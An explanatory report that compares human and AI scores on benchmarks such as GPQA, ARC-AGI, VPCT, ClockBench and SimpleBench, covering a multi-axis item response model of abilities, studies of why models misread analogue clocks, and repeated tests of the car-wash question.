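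The human scores come from different groups, so the comparison is rough. The 22% comes from people who had or were working towards PhDs in other fields, and it is below the 25% expected from guessing because of Diamond's filter. An average adult would presumably score around chance too. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on an earlier, easier version of the puzzles, so GPQA's non-experts could surely have solved most of them. The reversal was real, but nobody has given both tests to the same people to measure its exact size.

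### ARC-AGI and its three versions

ARC-AGI grew out of Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. In the first two versions, each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, as Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains. The solver works out the rule that turns each input into its output and applies it to a new input. Here is an invented task, much smaller than most real ones, with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

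```
             Input     Output
Example 1    3 . .     . . .
             . . 5     . . .
             . . .     3 . 5

Example 2    . 4 .     . . .
             . . .     . . .
             7 . .     7 4 .

New input    6 . 2       ?
             . . .
             . 8 .
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the answer has 6, 8 and 2 along the bottom row. The next task would have a different rule.

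ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with game-like environments in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule at launch. The score for a level is

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. The rule is strict for people as well, since someone who finished in 15 actions would score only 44%. A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't be compared with the share of puzzles solved on the older versions.

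The next table combines the latest scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with Faisal's (2026) figures for the standard setup, from *ARC Prize 2026*. According to ARC Prize, a model in the standard setup carries only its written notes from one move to the next. The developer's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| Who answered | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best reported | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
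|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% | no score |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | no score | no score |
| Average person tested | 77% | 60% | no score | no score |

The strongest models no longer show the reversal on these puzzles, but weaker ones still do. For example, Beam 1.0, from the American company Reflection, solves fewer than half as many ARC-AGI-2 tasks as the average person.

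Models scored high on GPQA before they made much progress on ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence against GPQA as a general measure. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95% on GPQA Diamond and 0.37% on the new test. GPT-5.5, with 93% on GPQA Diamond, got 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that models often understood what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. Its GPQA Diamond score was only about one point above Gemini's, so GPQA alone would not have shown one of the year's largest changes in what models could do.

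ARC-AGI scores may not measure a broad ability either. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, up from the previous record of 8%. ARC Prize credited better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, its gain over the older Opus 4.8 was far smaller. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, and Ning thinks this is what one would expect from training on similar games. Cognizant trained a tiny model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC puzzles, so it presumably can't do anything else. With two attempts per task, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, close to the average person's 77%.

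### A ball, some ramps and three buckets

The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) has 100 drawings of a ball above some ramps, with three buckets underneath. The model has to predict which bucket the ball will fall into. In a typical drawing, the ball might land on a ramp that slopes right, drop onto a lower ramp that slopes left, and roll into bucket 1. Three volunteers got every drawing right, according to Epoch AI's *VPCT*, while random guessing would score about 33%.

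Models have caught up here too. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) reports that the best score rose from below 50% in April 2025 to 91% within a year. In the paper's own test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%, but its accuracy fell to 4% when the buckets were turned upside down. Gemini was still right every time when asked directly whether the buckets were upside down. The paper concludes that models use a shortcut and don't understand the physics.

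That may go slightly too far, because the model could be tracing the ball's path correctly and naming the bucket underneath without checking whether a ball can enter it. People in a hurry might do the same, so the altered test needs human scores before anyone uses it to compare people with models. But the result means that the model's 96% on the original drawings is not evidence that it understands them as a person with the same score would.

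### The attempt to use one scale

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to put people on the single scale used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treated each group of people as another model and entered the group's published scores. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans came out as more capable than experts with PhDs.

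Part of the problem was missing data. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which count as difficult on this scale because models used to fail them. Skilled people from other fields had mostly taken difficult science tests and done badly on them. In a side experiment, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab filled some of the gaps by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human.

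A single scale has to rank GPQA as either harder or easier than ARC-AGI, but in 2025 GPQA was harder for people and easier for models. Filling gaps can't remove that reversal, so the lab dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI and VPCT, from its main results. The remaining benchmarks gave a sensible order, with experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that order covers only technical and scientific tests.

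### A model with four abilities

In September 2026 the lab published a new version that kept the human-easy benchmarks and used four scales, or axes, instead of one. It is an item response model, a type of statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. In the simplest kind, the probability that a person answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The lab's version gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, *a*₁ to *a*₄, which express how much each ability counts, along with a difficulty *d* and a guessing floor *g*. The weighted abilities are added up and the difficulty subtracted:

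*z* = *a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*

An S-shaped curve then turns *z* into a score between the guessing floor and 100%:

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For a test with four options, *g* is 0.25. A test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty has *z* = 0 and should score 62.5%, halfway between the 25% floor and 100%. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a formula in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

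A hypothetical example shows how a person and a model can swap ranks. The person has a puzzle ability of 2 and a science ability of −2, while the model has −1 and 2. Zero is a reference point, so abilities can be negative. The puzzle test has loadings of 1.5 on puzzle ability and 0.5 on science ability, and the science test reverses these loadings. Both tests have a difficulty of 1. Only the science test can be answered by guessing, which gives it a floor of 0.25 on the probability of a correct answer.

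| | Puzzle test | Science test |
|---|---|---|
| Person | *z* = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, score 73% | *z* = 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, score 29% |
| Model | *z* = −1.5 + 1 − 1 = −1.5, score 18% | *z* = −0.5 + 3 − 1 = 1.5, score 86% |

No single ability could produce these four expected scores. If both loadings are positive, more ability means a higher expected score on both tests. To score higher than the model on the puzzles but lower on the science questions, the person would need both more and less of that ability than the model. If we use a single scale, we have to attribute one of the two results to chance.

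### Where people and models ended up

The lab fitted this formula to a large table of model scores and to the scores of nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts and top performers. The resulting axes had no names, so the lab named each one after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
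| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | Above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks such as SWE-Bench Pro (software) and the Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | About level with skilled generalists |
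| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | Below people, but no recent models took the main tests |

GPQA and ARC-AGI define different axes, so in this model a high GPQA score is mainly evidence of one ability out of four. The ARC-AGI axis is called "fluid intelligence," psychologists' term for reasoning about new problems without relying on learned knowledge. That name is an interpretation, and Cognizant's tiny puzzle-solver is a reason to be cautious about it.

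On the science axis, the lab estimates a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 that models have passed each human group. For GPQA Diamond, it used scores of 0.22 for skilled generalists, 0.812 for domain experts and 0.946 for the best model. The gap between experts and the best model is wider on WMDP's chemistry questions, where the scores were 0.433 and 0.809.

This axis looks odd as a measure of science because every model on it since 2023 ranks above the human groups, even though GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA, far below the experts. Presumably the calculation attributes some of the experts' success on GPQA to their other abilities. The lab thinks the axis mostly rewards recall across a whole field. If so, it shows less about doing science than its name implies.

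### How much of this comes from the assumptions

Only 6% of the table is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and loadings fit equally well. When the lab ran the calculation without further assumptions, different runs produced two different sets of axes.

The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is a strict rule that, on every ability, experts are at least as good as skilled generalists, skilled generalists are at least as good as average humans, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second, which is applied less strictly, is that each new release in a family of models improves on the one before. With only the rule about people, the runs still produced two different sets of axes. All the runs agreed only when the lab used both assumptions, and they disagreed again when it used three axes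 instead of four.

No domain expert in the lab's table of human scores took ARC-AGI or VPCT, so the experts' position on the fluid axis comes largely from the rule that they can't be worse than generalists. That rule is plausible, but it makes the experts' lead over the best models closer to an assumption than a measurement. The lead may have since disappeared, because GPT-6.2 now solves 98.5% of ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the graduates.

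Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which has the same axes and fits the scores equally well but places the human groups differently. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the first solution has a 60% chance of being correct, since it may only reflect where the runs started. In the second solution, the human groups move up by 0.71 on average on the fluid axis, which leaves the best models below the average human. On the agentic axis they move down by 2.71. On the science axis they move by only 0.04, so models' lead there doesn't depend on which solution is right.

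The model also uses benchmark totals, while item response models are designed for answers to individual questions. Two test-takers who both score 60% on GPQA may have solved different questions, one mostly by recall and the other mostly by calculation. Their totals don't show this difference, and the model gives GPQA one set of loadings for all its questions.

The evidence for more than one axis is much stronger than the evidence for these particular four. The lab tested how well each version predicted scores left out of the calculation. On a logarithmic measure of accuracy, four axes beat one by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. The two added assumptions contributed only about 107 of those points. They help determine what the axes are and where people fall on them, but four axes still predict scores better than one without them.

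Better human data would help most, especially from people who take both easy and hard tests. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes an effort to get such data for ADeLe and tie its scales to the abilities of the world's population. ADeLe rates how much of each ability a question demands.

### Why one factor can fit models and fail for people

Across the four models at the start of this comparison, the correlation between GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 scores is 0.77. Adding one imaginary person who scores 22% on GPQA Diamond and 60% on ARC-AGI-2 changes it to −0.86. A straight line fitted to the four models alone would predict an ARC-AGI-2 score far below zero for this person. Four models are far too few to establish a real correlation, but the example shows that a pattern among models can be useless for predicting a person's score.

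A factor summarises how the test-takers in a table differ from one another, and models differ largely in age and amount of training. People differ from models in ways that hardly vary among the models themselves, so a table of models contains no information about those differences. For example, people have spent years watching objects fall, and no one has read more than a small fraction of the chemistry literature. Adding one person to a table of 156 models would barely change the share of variance that the factor explains, even if the factor described that person very badly.

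SimpleBench, the set of everyday trick questions, had nearly the same weight in the first component as GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's analysis of models alone. When people were added to the scale, SimpleBench was one of the eight benchmarks the lab had to remove, because ordinary people score 84% on it.

GPQA lacks what psychometricians call measurement invariance between people and models. A test has this property across two groups if members with the same ability have the same expected score, regardless of group. Without it, a test can rank the members of each group correctly and still mislead when used to compare the groups. GPQA can be an excellent guide to which models are generally stronger, but a model's higher score than chemists doesn't establish how it compares with them on anything else.

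## Experiments on reading analogue clocks

Reading an analogue clock is one of the simplest tasks on which models have done far worse than people. It is also easy to study, because a clock has only two or three hands and a researcher can change them one at a time to find out which step of reading the time goes wrong.

### The steps in telling the time

A reader has to find the hands, decide which is the hour hand, estimate the direction of each, and combine the two directions into a time. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Get It Right*, give formulas for the directions, measured clockwise from 12. At *h* hours and *m* minutes, they are

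hour hand = 30*h* + *m*/2 degrees

minute hand = 6*m* degrees

At 3:45 the minute hand is at 6 × 45 = 270°, pointing at the 9. The hour hand is at 90 + 22.5 = 112.5°, three-quarters of the way from the 3 to the 4.

Suppose a reader measures both angles perfectly but mixes up the hands. The reader takes the hand at 270° for the hour hand, pointing to the 9, and the hand at 112.5° for the minute hand, showing 112.5/6 = 18.75 minutes. The reader therefore reports about 9:19. A careful reader would notice the mistake, because at 9:19 the hour hand should be almost a third of the way from the 9 to the 10, at about 279°, but the hand in the picture is exactly on the 9.

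Telling the hands apart by their directions alone requires a good eye, and at some moments it is impossible. At 3:46:34, for example, the hands point in the same two directions as at 9:18:53, but swapped, so only length or thickness shows which hand is which. People mostly go by length and thickness anyway.

Another mistake is to read the hour as the numeral nearest the hour hand. At 3:45 the nearest numeral is 4, so the reader reports 4:45. Either mistake can make the answer wrong by an hour or more, while misjudging the minute hand by 6° changes it by one minute. The size of an error is therefore a clue to which step went wrong.

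### Lost in Time and ClockBench

*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested seven multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on 62 clocks. The best, Google's Gemini 2.0, got 22.6% exactly right. Answers had to be correct to the second, so Gemini got no credit for reading 10:40:15 as 10:39:15. But most errors were much larger. Gemini was off by an hour and 48 minutes on average, and three open models were off by an average of three hours or slightly more, which is what random guessing would give.

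Some of the clocks showed whole hours, so the minute hand pointed straight up. All seven models still misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, although only one misread 12:00. The models also tended to give a default answer. When a clock with no second hand showed 12:53, four of the seven answered 10:10, the time shown on most watches in advertisements.

Alek Safar's ClockBench, released in September 2025, is larger and keeps most of its pictures private. Safar drew 36 clock faces, some with Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colourful backgrounds, and set each to five different times, making 180 clocks. Of these, 37 show impossible times that the reader has to reject. Each clock has four questions, 720 in total. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* gives the first results, for 11 models and five people. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, with a median error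 of three minutes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly, with a median error of an hour. The weakest models had median errors of about three hours. For 61.7% of the clocks, no model gave the correct reading.

The sizes of the errors suggest that people mostly misjudged a hand's position by a few degrees, while models mixed up the hands, picked the wrong numeral or guessed.

In the other three questions about each clock, the model had to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. Models that read a clock correctly almost always got these right. This suggests that models struggle with reading the clock rather than with the arithmetic, though the evidence covers only the minority of clocks they could read, which were probably the easier ones.

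### How fast the scores rose

The best score rose quickly. A later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, ranks Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct first with 39.4%. Stanford HAI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High at 50.6% in March 2026. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7% by mid-September, compared with 90.7% for people. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the record may be higher now.

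The launch figures aren't quite comparable with the later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 13.3% to 18.9% with no new version of the model, and the human score rose slightly too. Illingworth mentions that Safar re-ran and expanded the benchmark, which probably explains both changes. Even measured from 18.9%, the improvement is 48 points in about a year, and people's lead fell from 72 points to 24.

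The improvement varied between developers and even between versions of the same model. In Stanford HAI's chart, GPT-5.2 High scores 15% and GPT-5.4 High scores 50.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 8.9%, the lowest of the 15 models shown, yet in the same survey it is only about one point behind the leader on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A general rise in ability would probably not have left Claude so much worse at reading clocks than at programming. OpenAI may have trained its models on pictures of clocks, or improved how they process images in general.

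### Do clock scores follow GPQA scores?

If GPQA and clock reading depended on the same ability, a change that raised GPQA scores should also raise clock scores. The ClockBench leaderboard includes two comparisons that come close to an experiment. GPT-5 Chat, which answers without long reasoning, scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, scored 11.1%. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL 235B, which answers directly, scored 39.4%, while the Thinking version, which reasons first, scored 14.4%. With 180 clocks, both gaps are at least five times the standard error, so chance can't explain them.

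Long reasoning is also the main difference between GPT-4o and o1, the pair behind the early jump in GPQA scores. On the 62 clocks that Saxena and colleagues used, GPT-4o got five right and o1 got three. So the change that raised GPQA scores most did not improve clock reading and may have made it worse. A correlation across models can't easily provide this kind of evidence that the two tests measure different abilities. In this comparison, long reasoning, the supposed cause of the GPQA gains, varies while much else about the model stays the same.

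The pairs aren't perfectly matched, since developers also train the two versions differently. Long reasoning can't be harmful in itself, because the models leading ClockBench since March 2026 have used high reasoning settings. ClockBench suggests that the task may require reasoning about the picture rather than about text. A model that has misjudged the hands can't correct this by writing more about them.

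The same happens with other instruments. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) introduced MeasureBench, which has 2,442 questions about pictures of gauges, rulers, meters and clocks. Switching on long reasoning in six models brought very little improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-5 Mini scored 22.0% on real photographs, slightly higher than the full GPT-5's 19.8%.

Across models of different generations, however, clock scores and GPQA scores rise together. The table has seven models with both scores. The GPQA scores come from Vals AI, Google and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Aggregate Digest. The clock scores come from ClockBench, Stanford HAI and Illingworth.

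| Model | GPQA Diamond | ClockBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 18.9% |
| o3 | 84% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 5.0% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two models. Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences *d* between each model's two ranks, and with seven models it is

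1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (7 × 48) = 1 − 12/336 ≈ 0.96

This correlation is high for two tests with so little in common, but it is weak evidence of a shared ability. Newer models tend to be better at both tasks, and three of the seven are successive versions of Gemini. The table also leaves out the two versions of GPT-5. If GPT-5 High ranked just above o3 on GPQA and GPT-5 Chat just above GPT-4o, which seems plausible given how much long reasoning helps on GPQA, adding them would lower the correlation to 0.60.

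Despite the correlation, two of the top models differ widely at reading clocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol score within a point of each other on GPQA, but GPT-5.6 Sol reads twice as many clocks correctly. Their GPQA scores would not help anyone choose between them for a job that involves reading dials.

### Too few clocks to learn from?

A common explanation is that models have seen too few useful pictures of clocks. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* adds that clock faces are hard to describe in words, and that sellers photograph watches at 10:10 because it looks attractive. A typical caption might mention a clock on a kitchen wall without giving the time, which does little to help the model connect the position of the hands with a time.

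Image generators seem to have learned advertisers' habit of setting clocks to 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 of them for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10. Models that read clocks can have the same bias. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 10:10 for 73% of the real clock photographs. A version with a tenth as many parameters overall, but an image-processing part of the same size, had a much weaker preference for 10:10 and about the same accuracy across all instruments. A larger language component evidently doesn't help if the model can't locate the hands, and it may strengthen the model's bias towards the time clocks usually show.

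Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on examples of one task, is a direct way to test whether training on more clocks would help. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) started with an early version of GPT-4o that consistently failed to read their computer-drawn clocks. After fine-tuning, it read new clocks from the same set fairly accurately. They then tested GPT-4.1, which could already read these clocks, on altered versions. Some had dials distorted like those in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and others had thinner hands with arrowheads. The table gives the average error on 150 clocks of each kind, before and after fine-tuning.

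| Clocks | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 min 52 s | 34 s | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 23 min | 13 min | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 min | 48 min | 22% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised patterns instead of learning to tell the time. The "before" column supports this conclusion, because thinner hands made GPT-4.1's average error 16 times larger but would hardly trouble a person. The "after" column is weaker support, because the fine-tuning used 300 examples from each of the sets, apparently including the distorted dials and thin hands. It therefore shows how fast the model learned each kind of clock, not whether practice on one kind carried over to another. The model's error in minutes also fell more on the strange clocks than on the standard ones.

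### Which step goes wrong

Fu and colleagues also sorted the errors on the thin-handed clocks. GPT-4.1 mixed up the hands on 45 of the 144 clocks they could classify. Its average error was two hours and 48 minutes on those 45, compared with about 15 minutes on the rest, so they account for about 84% of the total error. When the researchers drew a single hour hand and asked which mark it pointed to, the average error was only slightly larger for a thin hand (8.1°) than for a normal one (6.5°). The model could therefore identify where a thin hand pointed, but it seems to have learned to tell hands apart by their thickness, which stopped working when both were thin.

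In its summary of this work, Stanford HAI goes further, concluding that confusing the hands damages a model's sense of direction and that the difficulty lies less in training data than in how models combine visual cues. On clocks where the model confused the hands, the errors for the hour and minute hands averaged more than 80°. But swapping the hands would by itself produce errors of that size, since two random directions differ by 90° on average. The second hand is better evidence of a damaged sense of direction, because its error rose from about 5° to 25°. Training data clearly matter too, since a few hundred examples cut the errors on every kind of clock.

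*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks and Why That's Important* (2026), a blog post, isolates the steps more cleanly. One experiment replaced the clock with a half-circle of letters and a line pointing towards one of them. The line either reached the letters or stopped half or three-quarters of the way there. Later experiments used ten clock settings, five times each, and removed the difficulties one by one. The table shows the share of correct answers for two Anthropic models.

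| Picture | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Line reaches the letters | 100% | 94% |
| Line stops at three-quarters | 51% | 47% |
| Line stops at half | 53% | 27% |
| Clock with two long hands | 58% | 58% |
| Long hands, red for hours and blue for minutes | 76% | 86% |
| Coloured hands and a written rule about the hour | 80% | 82% |

To read a line that reaches the letters, a model only has to identify the letter next to the tip. If the line stops short, the model has to work out where it would land if extended, as it must with the hour hand of most clocks. A slightly blurred view of the line would cause small errors, which would double if the line were half as long. But poor precision can't explain some of Opus 4.7's errors on short lines, which were as large as 180°, meaning that it chose the opposite end of the scale.

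After the half-circle experiment, the author thought short hands explained all the errors, and tested this on clocks with two long hands. Accuracy was only 58%, partly because the hands now looked alike and were easy to swap. Opus read 3:00 as 12:15 all five times. Colouring the hands almost eliminated the swaps, and most of the remaining errors came from taking the numeral nearest the hour hand as the hour, such as reading 7:45 as 8:45.

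When asked, the models could explain correctly that an hour hand three-quarters of the way from 7 to 8 means 7:45, but they didn't apply this rule to the picture. Adding the rule to the instructions corrected several errors, but both models began to read 1:15 as 12:15, and overall accuracy barely changed. An earlier warning about the same mistake had also made Sonnet overcorrect.

These clock results are less reliable than the pointer results, which come from 1,110 trials. Fifty answers about ten clock settings are not independent, so the differences between the last two rows mean very little. The experiments still show that at least three separate steps can fail, which fits the variety of errors in the other studies.

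### Real photographs and synthetic clocks

If scarce data are the problem, developers can generate as many clock images as they need. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, was already doing this in 2024. Saxena and colleagues mention that it released a large set of synthetic clock images, rendered from different watch models, with its Molmo AI models.

Choi and colleagues tested how much training on drawn clocks helps a model read real ones. They collected 12,483 photographs of real clocks and labelled each with the time. They used 7,236 for training and the rest, which came from different collections, for testing. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, read 7.1% of the test photographs correctly after training on 12,000 drawings, 17.6% after 100,000, and at most 18.3% after a million. After training on the 7,236 photographs, it read 20.3% correctly. More realistic drawings, made with an image generator,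 worked slightly worse than plain ones, perhaps because the generator moved the hands a little.

Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from Meta, improved far more, from 1.4% to 45.8% accuracy after training on the photographs. Choi and colleagues then trained it to choose the right time over the one it would get by swapping the hands, but this added less than half a percentage point. This step could have helped only a little, because counting swapped answers as correct would have raised the 45.8% only to 48.1%. Mixed-up hands explain most of the error on thin-handed drawings, but in photographs a trained model mostly makes other mistakes. The final version read 63% of illustrated clocks and only 28% of wristwatches, which are small and often covered by reflections.

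### A narrow gap or weak generalisation?

One interpretation, supported by good evidence, is that models lack a narrow visual skill that targeted training can supply. Models usually get the later arithmetic right, can read a pointer that touches its label, and quickly become more accurate with training.

The other interpretation is that the errors show how poorly models generalise. A child who has learned on a toy clock can read a station clock or a watch without numerals. Models have needed practice with each variation, and even then they improve unevenly. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, and by that standard 18% accuracy after training on a million drawings is a very poor result. That result comes from a small model, though, and Llama's 44-point gain from about 7,000 photographs is much better. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many clocks their best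 models were trained on.

Newer models still seem to depend on familiar times. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks showing a requested time. They checked the pictures with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small network built only to read clocks. The table shows how often each reader's answer matched the requested time, with both hands within 6°.

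| Reader | Quarter-hours, such as 4:45 | Other times, such as 4:37 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 72% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 47% |
| Specialist network | 78% | 78% |

A mismatch can come from a badly drawn clock, so these figures don't directly measure how well each reader tells the time. But if the generator had drawn times that weren't at a quarter-hour badly, the specialist's figure should have dropped too. More likely, the general models misread many of those clocks. The specialist itself correctly read only 18.5% of the photographs that Choi and colleagues collected.

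The two interpretations are compatible. The missing skill seems to be mainly visual, and models seem to learn it one kind of clock at a time. People who can read a clock can usually still read it when the hands are thicker or thinner, so a person and a model with the same score on standard clocks may have learned quite different things.

The rise from 13.3% to 66.7% within a year shows that models of this general kind can learn to read most clocks, so the 2025 scores did not reflect a permanent limit. The scores don't show how the models improved. The models probably didn't memorise the answers, because most of the ClockBench pictures are private, but a developer could still have trained on millions of similar clocks. In that case, the gain would be little evidence of improvement at anything other than reading clocks.

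On the real photographs in MeasureBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly read 80% of digital displays, 32% of dials and 22% of rulers and other straight scales. Testers could run GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 on the same pictures to see whether they also improved at reading instruments other than clocks. If accuracy on pressure gauges and rulers rose about as steeply as accuracy on clocks, OpenAI probably improved its models' vision in general. If it hardly changed, OpenAI probably just trained them to read clocks.

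An even better test would use a dial that few developers would think to include in training. During the French Revolution, some clocks divided the day into ten hours of a hundred minutes each. Someone who can read an ordinary clock could probably read one of these after a short explanation. A model that did so on its first attempt would have learned something more general than how to read the clocks it was trained on.

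## Simple questions asked repeatedly and in varied wording

A model that misreads a clock may only have a problem processing images. Written questions rule out that explanation, and models have also answered some very easy ones incorrectly. Asking the same question several times, or with one detail changed, helps show whether a correct answer was luck.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday sense, and models that do well on GPQA tend to do well on it too. According to Epoch AI, it has 213 questions with six options each, meant to be fairly easy for people and hard for the models of the time. The questions cover space and time, social situations and trick wording. In an invented question of this kind, a waiter puts three cups on a tray, adds two more, turns the tray upside down and carries it to the kitchen. No cups are on the tray when he arrives, because they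 fell off when he turned it over, but someone who only adds the numbers will say five.

Nine people without specialist training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. The benchmark's website lists older scores of 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, according to SimpleBench, and Tabbit, a third-party site, reports 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. The gap between people and the best model has closed, but it is too early to say that models are ahead, because the latest score has a standard error of about two points and the nine people answered only some of the questions.

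The leaderboard averages five runs, which hides how consistently a model answers each question. A model that averages 80% might get the same 80% of questions right every time, or it might get each question right in four of the five runs. Someone who wanted to use the model would need to know which.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

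In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models with no other instructions. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models chose "drive" every time, 15 sometimes did and 33 never did.

Overall accuracy hardly changed with repetition, going from 21% in the single run to 20% (106 of 530 answers) in the ten-run test, although Wunderlich says the results got worse. The single run was misleading about which models were reliable. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", with the explanation that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. It then chose "walk" ten times out of ten, with much the same explanation. GLM-4.7 got the question wrong at first and then right six times out of ten.

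GPQA scores would have predicted these results poorly. GPT-5.1, which scores 88% on GPQA Diamond, never chose "drive", while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and cheaper model, always did. However, Gemini 3 Pro did well on both GPQA and this question, and one question can't establish how GPQA scores relate to performance on simple questions in general.

People also find the question less obvious than it sounds. Of 10,000 people surveyed, 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which got it right seven times out of ten, and calls the two about equally reliable. But the survey asked each person only once, so it measures how answers vary between people. Most respondents would probably give the same answer if asked again, whereas GPT-5 gave different answers to an identical question.

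In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because models have learned the answer. That can't be true of models in general, because Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll by the company behind the first test, recorded 36 out of 49 votes for walking, the wrong answer. When Opper polled 35 models, 22 recommended walking and 12 driving. The groups of models differed, so the polls don't show whether models are improving.

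### What a right answer shows

The text around a question can matter as much as the model, so honest tests of the same model can produce very different scores. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same question, with the distance changed to 100 metres. With only a short set of reasoning instructions, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

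Even a model that always answers "drive" may not be taking into account that the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for washing a car and for visiting a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. Distance shouldn't affect the answer when the car needs washing, but all seven models' preferences changed with distance in much the same way for both errands. Washing the car only shifted them towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres.

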